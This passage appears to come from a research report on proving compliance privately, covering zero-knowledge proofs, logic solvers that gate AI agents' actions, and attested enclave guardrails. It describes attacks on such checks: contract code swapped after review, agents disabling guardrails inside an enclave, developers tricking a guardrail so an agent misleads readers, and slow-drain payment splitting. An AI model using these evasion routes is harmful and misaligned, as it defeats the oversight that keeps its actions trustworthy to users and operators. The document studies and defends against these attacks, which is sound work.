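The same kind of proof can show that a person is over 18 without revealing their date of birth. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, an app for storing official credentials and showing them to websites and offices. Recital 14 says states "should integrate different privacy-preserving technologies, such as zero knowledge proof", so that a website can check a statement about someone without seeing the data behind it.

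Recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own, so Gopalakrishna overstates this one by reading it as an instruction to member states. The binding article requires only that the wallet's technical framework enable privacy-preserving techniques, and it doesn't name any.

The engineering was also slow to settle. In February 2026, zero-knowledge proof was the only discussion topic still open in the framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets, according to slides from TIIME (2026), a European meeting on digital identity. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that version 3.0 has since come out. Only a limited number of states were expected to meet the November 2026 deadline, according to a report on wallet tests quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. The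 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that such proofs do not limit what a website may ask for.

### Project Mandala

Central banks have tried something similar for international payments. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran Project Mandala with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore and nine commercial banks. The Bank of France also contributed. The experiment covered a loan from Singapore to Malaysia and a Korean company's purchase of unlisted Australian debt. Before any money moves, the banks' computers work out which rules apply, run the checks and bundle the evidence into what the project calls a compliance proof.

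Only part of that bundle is a zero-knowledge proof. An appendix to BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024) lists the evidence for each check.

| Check | Who runs it | Evidence for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Customer is not on a public sanctions list | The sending bank | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Customer is not on the receiving bank's private list | The two banks jointly | A commercial bank's signature |
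| Borrower is within Malaysia's limit on foreign-currency debt | The central bank, alone or jointly with a commercial bank | The regulator's signature |
| Transaction is within Korea's reporting thresholds | The sending bank, from its own records | None |

The sending bank proves that it correctly checked its customer against the public list, without revealing the customer's data. The proof includes a hash of the list, so the receiving bank can tell that the sender used the right version.

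The Malaysian check lets a commercial bank and the central bank test a loan against a borrowing limit without revealing their figures to each other. A Malaysian company needs the central bank's approval before its foreign-currency borrowing from unrelated foreign lenders exceeds 100 million ringgit. The commercial bank knows the size of the new loan, and the central bank knows what the company already owes. Suppose the company owes 60 million and wants another 30 million. The central bank picks a secret number, such as 500 million, and adds it to the existing debt, so the commercial bank sees only 560 million. The commercial bank adds the new loan and gets 590 million. The central bank adds its secret number to the limit and gets 600 million. The two banks then compare their totals using a protocol that reveals only which is larger. Since 590 is less than 600, the loan is within the limit.

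Other banks in the chain then receive the regulator's signature, which convinces them only if they trust the regulator. That trust seems reasonable here, because the central bank keeps the record of outstanding loans. But the need for it makes Mandala better evidence for private calculation between institutions than for zero-knowledge proofs of compliance.

The project showed that the parts work together, including with the Swift payment messaging system in a test environment. BIS gives no proving time for the sanctions check. In its benchmark, hashing, one of the operations involved, took from 18 seconds to three and a half minutes depending on the hardware, far longer than a range proof. BIS also leaves open who would be liable if one bank relied on another's faulty check, and says that regulators would first have to approve such proofs. A second phase, announced in November 2025 on BIS's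 *Project Mandala* page, is meant to measure the benefits. India, Kuwait and the Philippines have joined, and the Bank of Korea is no longer among the partners.

### Risk scores in ERC-8262

ERC-8262, which has moved from draft to review, handles a more complicated rule than a single cap. Up to eight screening companies each rate a user's risk from 0 to 100. Published weights determine how much each rating counts, and the score is

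score = 100 × (sum of each rating × its weight) / (sum of the weights).

The score runs from 0 to 10,000. If one company rates a user at 80 and another, with three times the weight, rates the same user at 20, the score is 3,500. The user proves that the score is below the public threshold (7,100 for the EU and 6,600 for the United States) without revealing the score or the ratings.

A public formula lets outsiders argue about the weights and thresholds, as advocates of public rules want. They might first ask where the thresholds come from, because DROO and colleagues label each one with the name of a law or regulator but cite no provision that sets the number. DROO and colleagues also acknowledge that each jurisdiction will have to decide whether to accept such proofs as evidence.

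Knowing the formula helps little if the user can make up the inputs. In the simplest version of the scheme, the screening companies sign nothing, so a user can enter zero for every rating and get a valid proof of low risk. DROO and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off. Their settings allow unsigned ratings for the EU and Britain. The settings for the United States, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates reject unsigned ratings and require at least two screening companies to sign for a full compliance result.

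### Rules that are not arithmetic

All these systems depend on rules that can be checked by calculation. Gopalakrishna lists thresholds, ranges, membership of a set, and combinations of these with "and", "or" and "not". Whether a message is appropriate for a client, for example, cannot be checked this way. If a language model makes that judgement, the gateway can record the input and output but cannot prove that the judgement was right.

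BIS faced the same limit, so it tested rules that contain numbers or lists. Even so, one of the Korean rules requires a bank to verify the purpose of a transfer above $5,000. A program can prove that the amount is above $5,000, but a person still has to decide whether the stated purpose is believable. A public formula can express less of a legal rule the more that rule depends on purpose, intent or reasonableness.

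### Gaming a published threshold

People who favour secret policies object, more basically, that publishing a threshold shows people how to stay just under it. An agent can avoid sign-off on a $110,000 payment by splitting it into two payments of $55,000, each with a valid proof.

The insurer can stop that trick by capping the total for a month. It can then add up the commitments to all the month's payments and ask for a proof that the sum is within the cap. Two payments of $55,000 add up to $110,000, which is over the cap, so no proof exists. The insurer still sees none of the individual amounts, but it must be sure that it holds a commitment for every payment.

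But a better rule would be public too, so people could still look for ways around it. Korea's $100,000 reporting threshold for securities purchases applies to the total for a calendar year, so splitting a purchase in two within the year does not avoid it. However, under the formula BIS gives, only purchases above $5,000 count towards the total, which restarts on 1 January. Twenty-two purchases of $5,000, worth $110,000 together, would therefore add nothing to it.

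ERC-8262 has the same difficulty with structuring, the practice of splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold, such as $10,000 in the United States. A user can prove that up to 16 hidden payments show no sign of structuring. The standard requires operators to publish the exact test, including how close to the threshold a payment must be to look suspicious. A money launderer can read that figure and choose smaller payments. The standard's example of a clean record has four payments within 50 minutes that add up to $12,200.

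How much harm it does to publish a rule depends on what the rule is for. Malaysia's debt limit exists to keep foreign borrowing down, so a company that reads the limit and borrows less is doing what the central bank wants. A test for structuring looks for signs of money laundering, and a launderer who learns to pass it is still laundering money. Public rules work well for limits like Malaysia's, while fraud filters and audit selection need some secrecy.

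The purchasing firm has a public rule and a private one. It can prove that the $70,000 payment is within the insurer's public limit without mentioning its own $60,000 limit. The insurer then correctly learns that the payment is within its limit, but not that the agent broke the firm's limit at 12:30.

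## The case for checking actions with a logic solver

Many organisations that deploy AI agents have a second language model review the agent's proposed actions. People who favour logic solvers object that the second model's verdict can change from one run to the next, and that an attacker can sway it through the text the model reads. They want compliance to follow logically from a written policy, so that anyone who accepts the policy and the facts must accept the verdict. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this case for agents with access to money and files. Speed is not much of an obstacle, since the formal check in their money-transfer test took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

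### Encoding the $70,000 payment

Version 2 of the purchasing firm's policy says that every payment must satisfy

signed_off or amount ≤ 60,000.

To test the 12:30 payment, the firm's software gives the solver the facts and the negation of the policy:

1. amount = 70,000
2. not signed_off
3. not (signed_off or amount ≤ 60,000)

The third line means that nobody signed off and the amount is above $60,000. All three lines can be true together, so the solver returns "satisfiable" and gives an example of a violation, a payment of $70,000 without sign-off. Under version 1, the third line requires an amount above $80,000, which contradicts the first line, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". No violation is consistent with the facts, so the payment complies.

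The solver checks the facts against the negated policy so that missing facts lead to a refusal. Suppose the software forgot to include the second line. The solver would find a case in which nobody signed off and report a possible violation. If it instead checked whether the facts and the policy itself could be true together, it could find a case in which somebody had signed off and return "satisfiable" for a payment that broke the rule.

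Contradictory facts are more dangerous. If the record gives the amount as both $70,000 and $90,000, no set of values fits it, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" under any policy. The software therefore has to check first that the facts are consistent.

A solver is more useful than an ordinary comparison only when a fact is uncertain. Suppose the invoice is for €70,000 and the firm expects to pay between $1.10 and $1.20 per euro. Under version 1, the solver would find a violation, such as a payment of $80,500 at a rate of $1.15. For an invoice of €65,000, it would return "unsatisfiable", meaning that no rate in the range produces a violation, because even at $1.20 the payment is only $78,000.

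### Translating a written policy into logic

Most organisations write their policies in prose, so somebody has to translate them into logic before a solver can use them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a service Amazon sells for this, called Automated Reasoning checks. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives fuller results.

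The service first turns a policy document into logic. A language model works through the document passage by passage and writes variables and rules, and the software merges variables that mean the same thing. The customer can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them on examples.

The service then checks a chatbot's answers against those rules. Three language models separately translate each question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares the translations. By default, the service continues only if all three translations have the same meaning. The answer is "valid" if the policy and the premises imply the conclusion, and "invalid" if they rule it out. If they do neither, the result is "satisfiable", and the service gives one scenario in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong. Other results cover premises that contradict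 the policy, text that the models could not translate, and text that they translated differently.

An and colleagues use a park's admission fees as an example. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. Admission costs $35.75 with the full 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and tax. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of credit, although anyone who uses it gets only a 25% discount. The solver found that $15 of credit brings the total down to just under $35.34. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, had accepted the chatbot's answer.

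Amazon advertises soundness above 99%. The test behind that figure used 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies. Of these, 377 were correct, and most of the rest were correct answers that the researchers had altered, for instance by removing a condition or negating the claim. The service judged each pair three times, which made 1,689 decisions. It approved 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. An and colleagues define soundness as

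1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A program that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report others. An outsider who receives an approval will care more about precision, the share of approvals that were right. Precision was 94.4% (169 of 179 approvals). The service also approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. The other correct answers would go back to the chatbot for revision or to a person.

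These results don't show a large advantage over asking other models. On the same data, a panel of three language models that had to agree was right in 92.4% of its approvals, and it approved more than twice as many correct answers as the solver did. The solver's reasoning was exact, but it started from translations that language models had written.

The test used rules that nobody had corrected. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, human review of the rules cut wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. The case study used only 62 test items, and the reviewers had run some of them while revising the rules. The review took several person-hours, partly because the policy was unclear. It says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it doesn't say whether this includes passengers who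 travelled anyway.

Payments are easier to check than chatbot answers because the amount and time are already data. Only the policy needs translating into logic, and the firm can have people check that translation once and then reuse it. Checking payments this way also avoids the 5 to 15 seconds that Amazon's service takes to check each answer.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests translations of rules into logic without needing a correct version to compare them with. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The trial used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on rules from the Texas Transportation Code and Parks and Wildlife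 Code. Even after repairs, the rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as those that passed, according to an automatic comparison of the texts.

The check therefore helps find rules that a person should read, but passing it doesn't prove that a translation is right. If the first step drops an exception, the English version may faithfully describe the rule without it, and the second logical version will then match the first.

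### Checking a range of future prices

A payment can comply when the solver checks it and still break the policy when it takes effect. On a blockchain, other people's transactions may go through first and change prices, or the owner of a token may raise its transfer fee. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) calls this state drift and combines a solver with limits that the agent's wallet enforces.

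The system first simulates the proposed transaction to see what the wallet would lose and gain. The solver then looks for a price within 0.5% of the current one at which the transaction would break the policy. The policy allows a loss, beyond payments to approved recipients, of at most

3% of the value sent + $25.

If the solver finds no such price, the system sets minimum results for the transaction, such as the least the wallet must receive. A second run of the solver proves that any outcome meeting those minimums also satisfies the policy. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the minimums in a single step, and cancels the whole transaction if any minimum is not met.

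Suppose an agent swaps $10,000 of a dollar-backed token for ether worth $9,950 in the simulation. The system requires the wallet to receive at least 99% of that ether. In the worst case, the wallet receives only that minimum, the ether is worth 0.5% less than expected, and the token is worth 0.5% more, which makes the loss about $249. The policy allows a loss of up to $326.50, so the system signs.

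Ghosh tested the design on 260 scripted scenarios. It prevented 131 of the 140 harmful ones and let through 117 of the 120 harmless ones. In 50 of the harmful scenarios, an attacker changed something between the check and the transaction. The attacker never gained anything, whereas a version without the wallet's limits missed all 50. The nine harmful scenarios that the design failed to prevent were all slow drains, in which the agent made 20 to 30 swaps that each lost about 1.8%, within the 3% allowance. A separate budget of $5,000 per session capped the total loss. The median check took 0.16 seconds.

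On a subset with 60 harmful scenarios, Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the attacks, while a language model acting as reviewer prevented 58.3%. In one type of attack, the attacker replaced a trading contract's code after the check. The reviewer approved two of five such transactions when it was given only the proposed calls. It approved all five when it was also given the simulation, which looked harmless because it ran before the replacement. These results support the argument against relying on another model's review, although Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios.

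Much of the protection came from the wallet's limits. Ghosh concedes that this policy doesn't need a solver, since the worst case is always at one end of each price range and a short program could check the ends. The solver would matter for more complicated policies, such as one that ties several prices together. Although the solver's reasoning was correct, an audit of the first draft found that the system counted the amount the agent meant to pay instead of the amount that arrived, so a token's owner could skim off part of a payment through fees.

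### Policies that depend on earlier actions

To catch an agent that splits a large payment in two, a checker needs a record of the agent's earlier actions. Two systems from 2026 use Lean 4, a programming language in which people can also prove theorems about their programs, to express policies that depend on such a record. Each time the agent acts, these systems run a checker whose properties people have already proved, instead of searching for a counterexample.

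*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks every call an agent makes to an outside tool. Its rules can depend on whether a condition held at the previous relevant event, whether a matching event happened at least once, or whether a condition has held ever since some event. Each of these tests can be limited to a period of time and to a single customer or order. The purchasing firm could forbid a second unsigned payment to the same supplier within 30 days, which would stop the split. LeanGuard denies any action that no rule permits or for which the policy needs a missing fact. The researchers proved that the checker's decisions always match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language.

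The tests of LeanGuard used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with five Qwen models of different sizes. A language model drafted the 45 rules and people corrected them. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it, as expected of a system that runs nothing without approval. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, but the change was not significant.

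A better test of the rules is whether they reduced violations of the original written policies. Another language model read the records and found violations in 9.7% of the unguarded sessions and 6.5% of the guarded ones. Some of the remaining violations may involve requirements that the Lean rules leave out, and others may be the reviewing model's mistakes.

DTap, a second benchmark, contains deliberate attacks. LeanGuard cut the success rate of attacks made through direct instructions from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the agents permission only to read data, so LeanGuard also blocked legitimate changes. That restriction accounts for most of the lost usefulness and probably much of the protection.

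LeanGuard also describes a tool that looks for a permitted version of a refused action. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and asks to spend 70, the tool can propose 40 and prove that the policy allows it. It found a permitted version for 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, in a median of two milliseconds. So far it works only on recorded refusals.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and university researchers, checks the actions of agents that run commands on a computer. Its policies attach labels to data, and the labels follow the data from file to file. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and the file takes on the label "sensitive". When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether refuses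 it. A checker that examined only the command could not tell the two uploads apart.

The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do, so Tether first runs it on a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds back network requests. It records which files the command reads and writes, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. If a program reads a sensitive file and then writes another, Tether labels the second file sensitive too as a precaution, even if no data passed between them.

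The researchers tested one policy on recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked every attack within its scope, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless sessions on the first benchmark and 5.0% on the second. The scope excludes attacks that work through databases or background programs, whose data Tether cannot trace in detail, and attacks that are harmful only because of what they mean.

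### Why an outsider needs more than the verdict

All these systems return their verdicts to the organisation that runs them. A supplier that receives "unsatisfiable" from the purchasing firm has no more evidence of compliance than if the firm had written "we complied", and the supplier can't rerun the solver without the policy.

Solvers can also produce a certificate, a step-by-step argument that a much simpler program can check. Certificates were developed because solvers run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and have bugs. For an "unsatisfiable" result, the usual certificate is a resolution refutation. Resolution takes two statements, "A or p" and "B or not p", and concludes "A or B". A refutation repeats this until nothing is left, which is a contradiction. For the payment under version 1, it could start from three statements:

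1. There is a violation. (the assumption to refute)
2. There is no violation, or the amount is above $80,000. (from the policy)
3. The amount is not above $80,000. (from the facts)

The first two give "the amount is above $80,000". Combining that with the third leaves nothing, so there is no violation.

The certificate contains the firm's secret limit. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary checking requires disclosing the whole argument. Amazon's service has the same problem, because the information it can supply for someone else to repeat its reasoning includes the relevant rules. Checking a violation is no more private, since an outsider needs the rule to see that the solver's example breaks it.

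### Checking a refutation in zero knowledge

Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, found a practical way to check a refutation without seeing it. Their method turns each statement into a polynomial. Every basic claim, such as "there is a violation", gets its own number, and so does its negation. If a and b are the numbers of two claims, the statement that at least one of them is true becomes

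(X − a)(X − b).

If one such polynomial divides another, every claim in the first statement also appears in the second. That makes it possible to check a resolution step by multiplying polynomials and comparing the results. The verifier tests the comparison at a random point, where two different polynomials almost never agree. The whole check has four parts:

1. The prover commits to every statement in the refutation.
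2. For each step, it fetches two earlier statements without revealing which ones.
3. It proves that the next statement follows from them.
4. It shows that the last statement is empty, which is the contradiction.

The verifier learns the number of steps in the refutation and the size of its longest statement. Luo and colleagues used the method to verify properties of Windows and Linux device drivers, each in under five minutes. Larger programs took up to about three hours, and the method ran out of memory on a refutation with 600,000 steps.

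A payment limit involves arithmetic, which this first protocol could handle only after translation into true-or-false claims. *ZKSMT* (2024), by Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, added rules for equality and whole-number arithmetic. It checked most refutations from a standard software-verification tool in a few seconds, and the longest took 39 seconds. It checked a six-step refutation in two seconds, while a general-purpose zero-knowledge system took an hour and 51 minutes.

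Karthikeyan and colleagues reduced the memory that the 2022 protocol needs. Solvers often combine several resolution steps into a chain, but the earlier protocol split each chain and stored every intermediate statement. The new version keeps the chains and makes them all the same length so their length reveals nothing about the argument. With 32 gigabytes of memory, it certified 357 of 510 refutations from a 2002 solver competition, compared with 220 for the earlier protocol.

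| System | Kind of refutation | Largest reported success | What the verifier also learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | True-or-false claims | 64,000 long steps in about 3 hours | Number of steps, longest statement |
| Luick and colleagues | Also equality and whole-number arithmetic | 200,000 steps in about 3 hours | Size of the proof, how often it uses each rule |
| Karthikeyan and colleagues | True-or-false claims | 357 of 510 competition problems | Number and length of chains, longest statement |

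*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to formulas containing "for every" and "there exists". The 2022 protocol requires the verifier to take part, so a firm would have to repeat the proof for each supplier. A later alternative produces a file that anyone can check, but in some tests it needed about ten times as much memory.

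These protocols mainly hide the argument. The verifier still sees the formula being refuted, which for the purchasing firm contains the policy. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, show that hiding the formula too, without other safeguards, would let a dishonest prover forge it. The firm could put two contradictory statements into its hidden policy, such as "the limit is $60,000" and "the limit is $80,000", and then produce a valid refutation for any payment.

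Shen and colleagues divide the formula into a secret part and a public part, and add checks on each and on how they fit together. They applied this to chip designs, where a vendor can prove that its secret circuit does exactly what a public specification requires, though the circuit's size is revealed. The method handled practical components, including part of the AES encryption algorithm. A secret payment policy would need similar checks to show that the hidden formula matches the registered commitment and doesn't contradict itself.

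None of this is necessary for the $70,000 payment. The facts are fixed, so the firm only has to apply its policy to them, and a zero-knowledge proof of that calculation is enough. Even for the euro invoice, the firm could just check the highest exchange rate. A hidden refutation would be worth the extra work when many rules interact and the facts are uncertain, or when the firm wants to prove something about every payment its policy could allow, such as that none breaks the legal rule.

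## The case for attested hardware instead of mathematical proof

Suppose the purchasing firm adds a rule that its agent may not pay for gifts to officials. No formula can pick out invoices for such gifts, so the firm has a language model read each invoice and answer "allow" or "deny". A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model gave that answer, but the proof would have to cover billions of multiplications for every invoice.

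People who favour attested hardware see no need for a mathematical proof, because an enclave can run the checking program as ordinary software. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitive for this kind of work. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attestable Audits* that hardware can give similar guarantees. The regulator or counterparty gives up mathematical certainty about the calculation and relies instead on the company that makes the hardware.

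### Measuring, signing and checking

An attestation contains two hashes. The first, the measurement m, covers the published program and the firmware beneath it. The platform takes this measurement before the firm loads its secret input s, so m reveals nothing about s. The program then computes a result r from s and a public input x, such as the invoice, and gives the platform the second hash, d = H(x, r).

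The platform signs m and d with a key that nobody should be able to extract from the hardware. A chain of certificates connects that key to the vendor, which is Amazon for Nitro Enclaves and Intel for machines that use TDX. The supplier follows the certificates back to the vendor's published key to check the signature and then recomputes both hashes.

The platform signs any d that the program gives it. A dishonest program could submit the hash of a result it never computed, and the signature would still be valid. The supplier can rule that out only by reading the source code or relying on someone who has.

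Neither hash identifies the secret input. If s is the firm's policy, the firm could load one that allows everything. To prevent this, the program would also have to hash the policy with its random number and include the resulting commitment C in d. The attestation would then support the same claim as an ERC-8354 proof, that a policy matching C allows this action.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues tested their system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and chats on its owner's behalf. They ran it in a Nitro Enclave as a Telegram bot, and users could ask for an attestation in the chat. One guardrail they tried was Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other was Loki, which picks out factual claims in a reply and checks them by searching the web.

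The enclave made responses 25% to 38% slower, depending on the test data, and guardrail checks 28% to 30% slower. The researchers attribute the slowdown to encryption and the enclave's indirect network connection. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to make and 5 to check. The percentages are rough because response times varied so much. On one set of test data, responses in the enclave averaged 2.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

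The machine cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 for a month of continuous use. That is 18.5 times the price of the $0.0104-an-hour machine that would have been enough without an enclave, but the ratio overstates the enclave's cost because it compares a mid-sized machine with a very small one. The larger machine was necessary because the guardrail and its whole operating system have to fit in the enclave's memory.

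They also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. The check caught every change. This shows that the software compares the hashes correctly, but it doesn't test whether the hardware can resist an attack.

The language models ran outside the enclave, on other companies' online services. The agent used GPT-5.1 and the safety guardrail used Llama Guard 3. The attestation therefore shows that the published code sent the text to a service that was supposed to run Llama Guard and then handled the answer as the code specifies. The user still has to trust that the service ran the right model. For the attestation to cover the model itself, the purchasing firm would have to run it inside an enclave, and the timings don't include how long that would take.

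### Why an attested guardrail is not proof of safety

Both guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Loki caught 81% of the false claims but rejected 39% of the true ones. An attestation would have been equally valid whether the verdict was right or wrong.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent whose developer has learned to trick the guardrail. The agent misleads its readers and attaches a valid attestation to every reply. Keeping the guardrail secret would make such tricks harder, but users can't interpret its measurement unless someone they trust has read the program.

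The attestation doesn't cover the secret part, the agent, because it enters the enclave after the measurement. If the agent can run commands there, it may be able to switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of text instructions, with no code of their own. They also want users to insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends, since few users can judge one for themselves.

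### Testing a secret model with a secret test

Schnabl and colleagues show how a regulator's involvement can keep more of the process private. They consider an AI developer that won't reveal its model and an auditor that won't reveal its test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test. An enclave then starts, creates a new encryption key and attests to it. The developer and the auditor check the attestation and encrypt their files so that only this enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with hashes of the model and the test.

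When a customer uses the model, another enclave confirms that it has loaded the model recorded in the log and signs each reply together with the score. The purchasing firm could do the same with the model that reads its invoices. A regulator would approve a secret set of sample invoices, and the supplier would learn that the model behind each verdict had passed.

The prototype ran the language model Llama 3.1 inside the enclave. The researchers used a version with 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) and compressed it to save memory. Speeds are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

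| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves could not use, had a much larger effect. With the enclave, the model cost about 48 times as much to run as on a GPU, and a 100-token answer would take nearly a minute. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

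The compressed model also scored lower on a general-knowledge exam, with 51.4% against 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclave support to cut the overhead to about five times, but did not test any.

### What it costs to prove a model's answer

The best argument for attested hardware is that mathematical proofs take so long to generate. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno and colleagues report 38 seconds to prove a calculation by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. A much smaller model, nanoGPT, took 14 seconds. The developers of ezkl, an older proof system, had reported 237 seconds for nanoGPT, plus more than 400 seconds to generate keys. Jolt Atlas's proof time for nanoGPT is about 17 times shorter, but this comparison is only approximate because the two times come from separate benchmarks.

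*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* has more recent measurements for small models. Its framework, ZKMLOps, runs existing proof systems as part of an audit. On a desktop-class computer, proving a decision by simple models that predict income or credit risk took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, about 100,000 times as long as making the decision. Proofs for an image-recognition model took about 7.8 seconds whether the model had 415,000 parameters or 3.5 million, because the proof system padded every version to the same size.

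| What the system did | Parameters | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved a credit-risk prediction | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* |
| Proved an image classification | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* |
| Proved a GPT-2 calculation | 125 million | 38 seconds | Benno and colleagues |
| Ran and attested a Llama Guard 3 check, with the model outside the enclave | 8 billion | 0.64 seconds | Jin and colleagues |

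Llama Guard 3 has 64 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If proving time grew in proportion, proving a single pass through Llama Guard 3 would take about 40 minutes on that laptop, assuming the laptop had enough memory. A server with GPUs would be faster, but it would need to be thousands of times faster to match the attested check. Proving the language model's verdict is not yet practical for a payment that has to go out within seconds.

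The proof may also cover a slightly different model than the one the firm uses. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they round a model's parameters. Benno and colleagues also shrink the inputs to some of the model's internal functions, which reduces the computation the proof needs but changes the model's output. They consider the change acceptable for most uses. A borderline "allow" or "deny" verdict could still change, so the firm would need to use the altered model for its real decisions too.

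None of this applies to the firm's $60,000 limit, because a threshold proof takes a few milliseconds and an attestation takes 98. The speed argument for hardware is strong when a language model or another large program applies the policy, but it doesn't hold when the policy is a simple comparison.

### When a full proof is worth the price

The time a proof takes to make matters less if nobody is waiting for it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* recommends full proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor picks one past decision to check. In its example, a bank has to show that a credit score came from the approved model. The bank makes the proof when the auditor asks, and the auditor can check it months later without trusting a chip maker.

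For a continuous stream of decisions, the paper considers proving only a random sample. A chain of hashes fixes the record of all the others. If a share α of decisions gets a proof, the average cost per decision is

α × (time to prove) + (1 − α) × (time to decide).

For the income model, a proof takes 594 milliseconds and a decision takes almost no time, so proving one decision in a thousand should take about 0.6 milliseconds per decision on average. The measured average was 1.49 milliseconds. The paper describes this as four orders of magnitude less than the time for a full proof, but it is only about 400 times less. The measurement is also shaky because it covered three runs of 300 decisions each, which at one in a thousand means about one proof in total. For the credit model, the sampled runs took less time than the model does on its own, so they evidently contained no proofs.

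Sampling gives a regulator much more than it gives a supplier. If the firm breaks its policy k times, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those decisions is

1 − (1 − α)^k.

If an auditor samples one decision in a thousand, a single forbidden payment has a 0.1% chance of being picked. If the firm makes 1,000 forbidden payments, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one. A regulator looking for a pattern of violations may find that useful, as long as the firm can't predict which decisions the auditor will pick, but a supplier who wants to know about one $70,000 payment learns almost nothing.

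An audit on demand has another weakness, which the paper calls the deployment integrity gap. The bank's proof shows that the approved model gives this score, but the bank could keep that model for auditors and use a different one for its customers. The paper suggests attesting to the program that serves customers. The hardware can then show which model is in daily use, while the proof shows that a particular score came from that model.

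### What can go wrong with the hardware

Jin and colleagues argue that their system adds no new party to trust, because the developer already relies on the cloud company, Amazon, to run the agent. That is true for the developer, but the supplier who receives the attestation may have no relationship with Amazon, and still has to trust it to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key.

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that inferred secrets from a processor's physical behaviour, interfered with the enclave while it was running, or confused its memory. The measurement includes the firmware version and the enclave's software, so outsiders can reject a version once its flaw is known. They cannot be sure about earlier attestations, because someone may already have known about the flaw.

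It also matters who controls the machine. The purchasing firm has a reason to tamper with its own evidence. It has no physical access to the processor when it rents an enclave from a cloud company, but it can spend as long as it likes attacking hardware in its own office. A supplier should therefore give less weight to an attestation from a machine the firm owns.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on hardware from several vendors, so that each outsider can choose which vendor to trust. A cheating firm would then have to break the enclave that the supplier relies on. This weakens privacy, because every enclave would hold the secret policy and a flaw in any of them could expose it.

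### What can go wrong with a proof system

With a zero-knowledge proof, users don't have to trust a chip maker, but they do have to trust a lot of complicated code. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug in OpenVM, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. The bug was in a library for pairings, which are operations on elliptic-curve points that many systems use to check signatures and proofs. The library accepted a helper value from the prover without properly checking it, so a malicious prover could make any false pairing equation look true.

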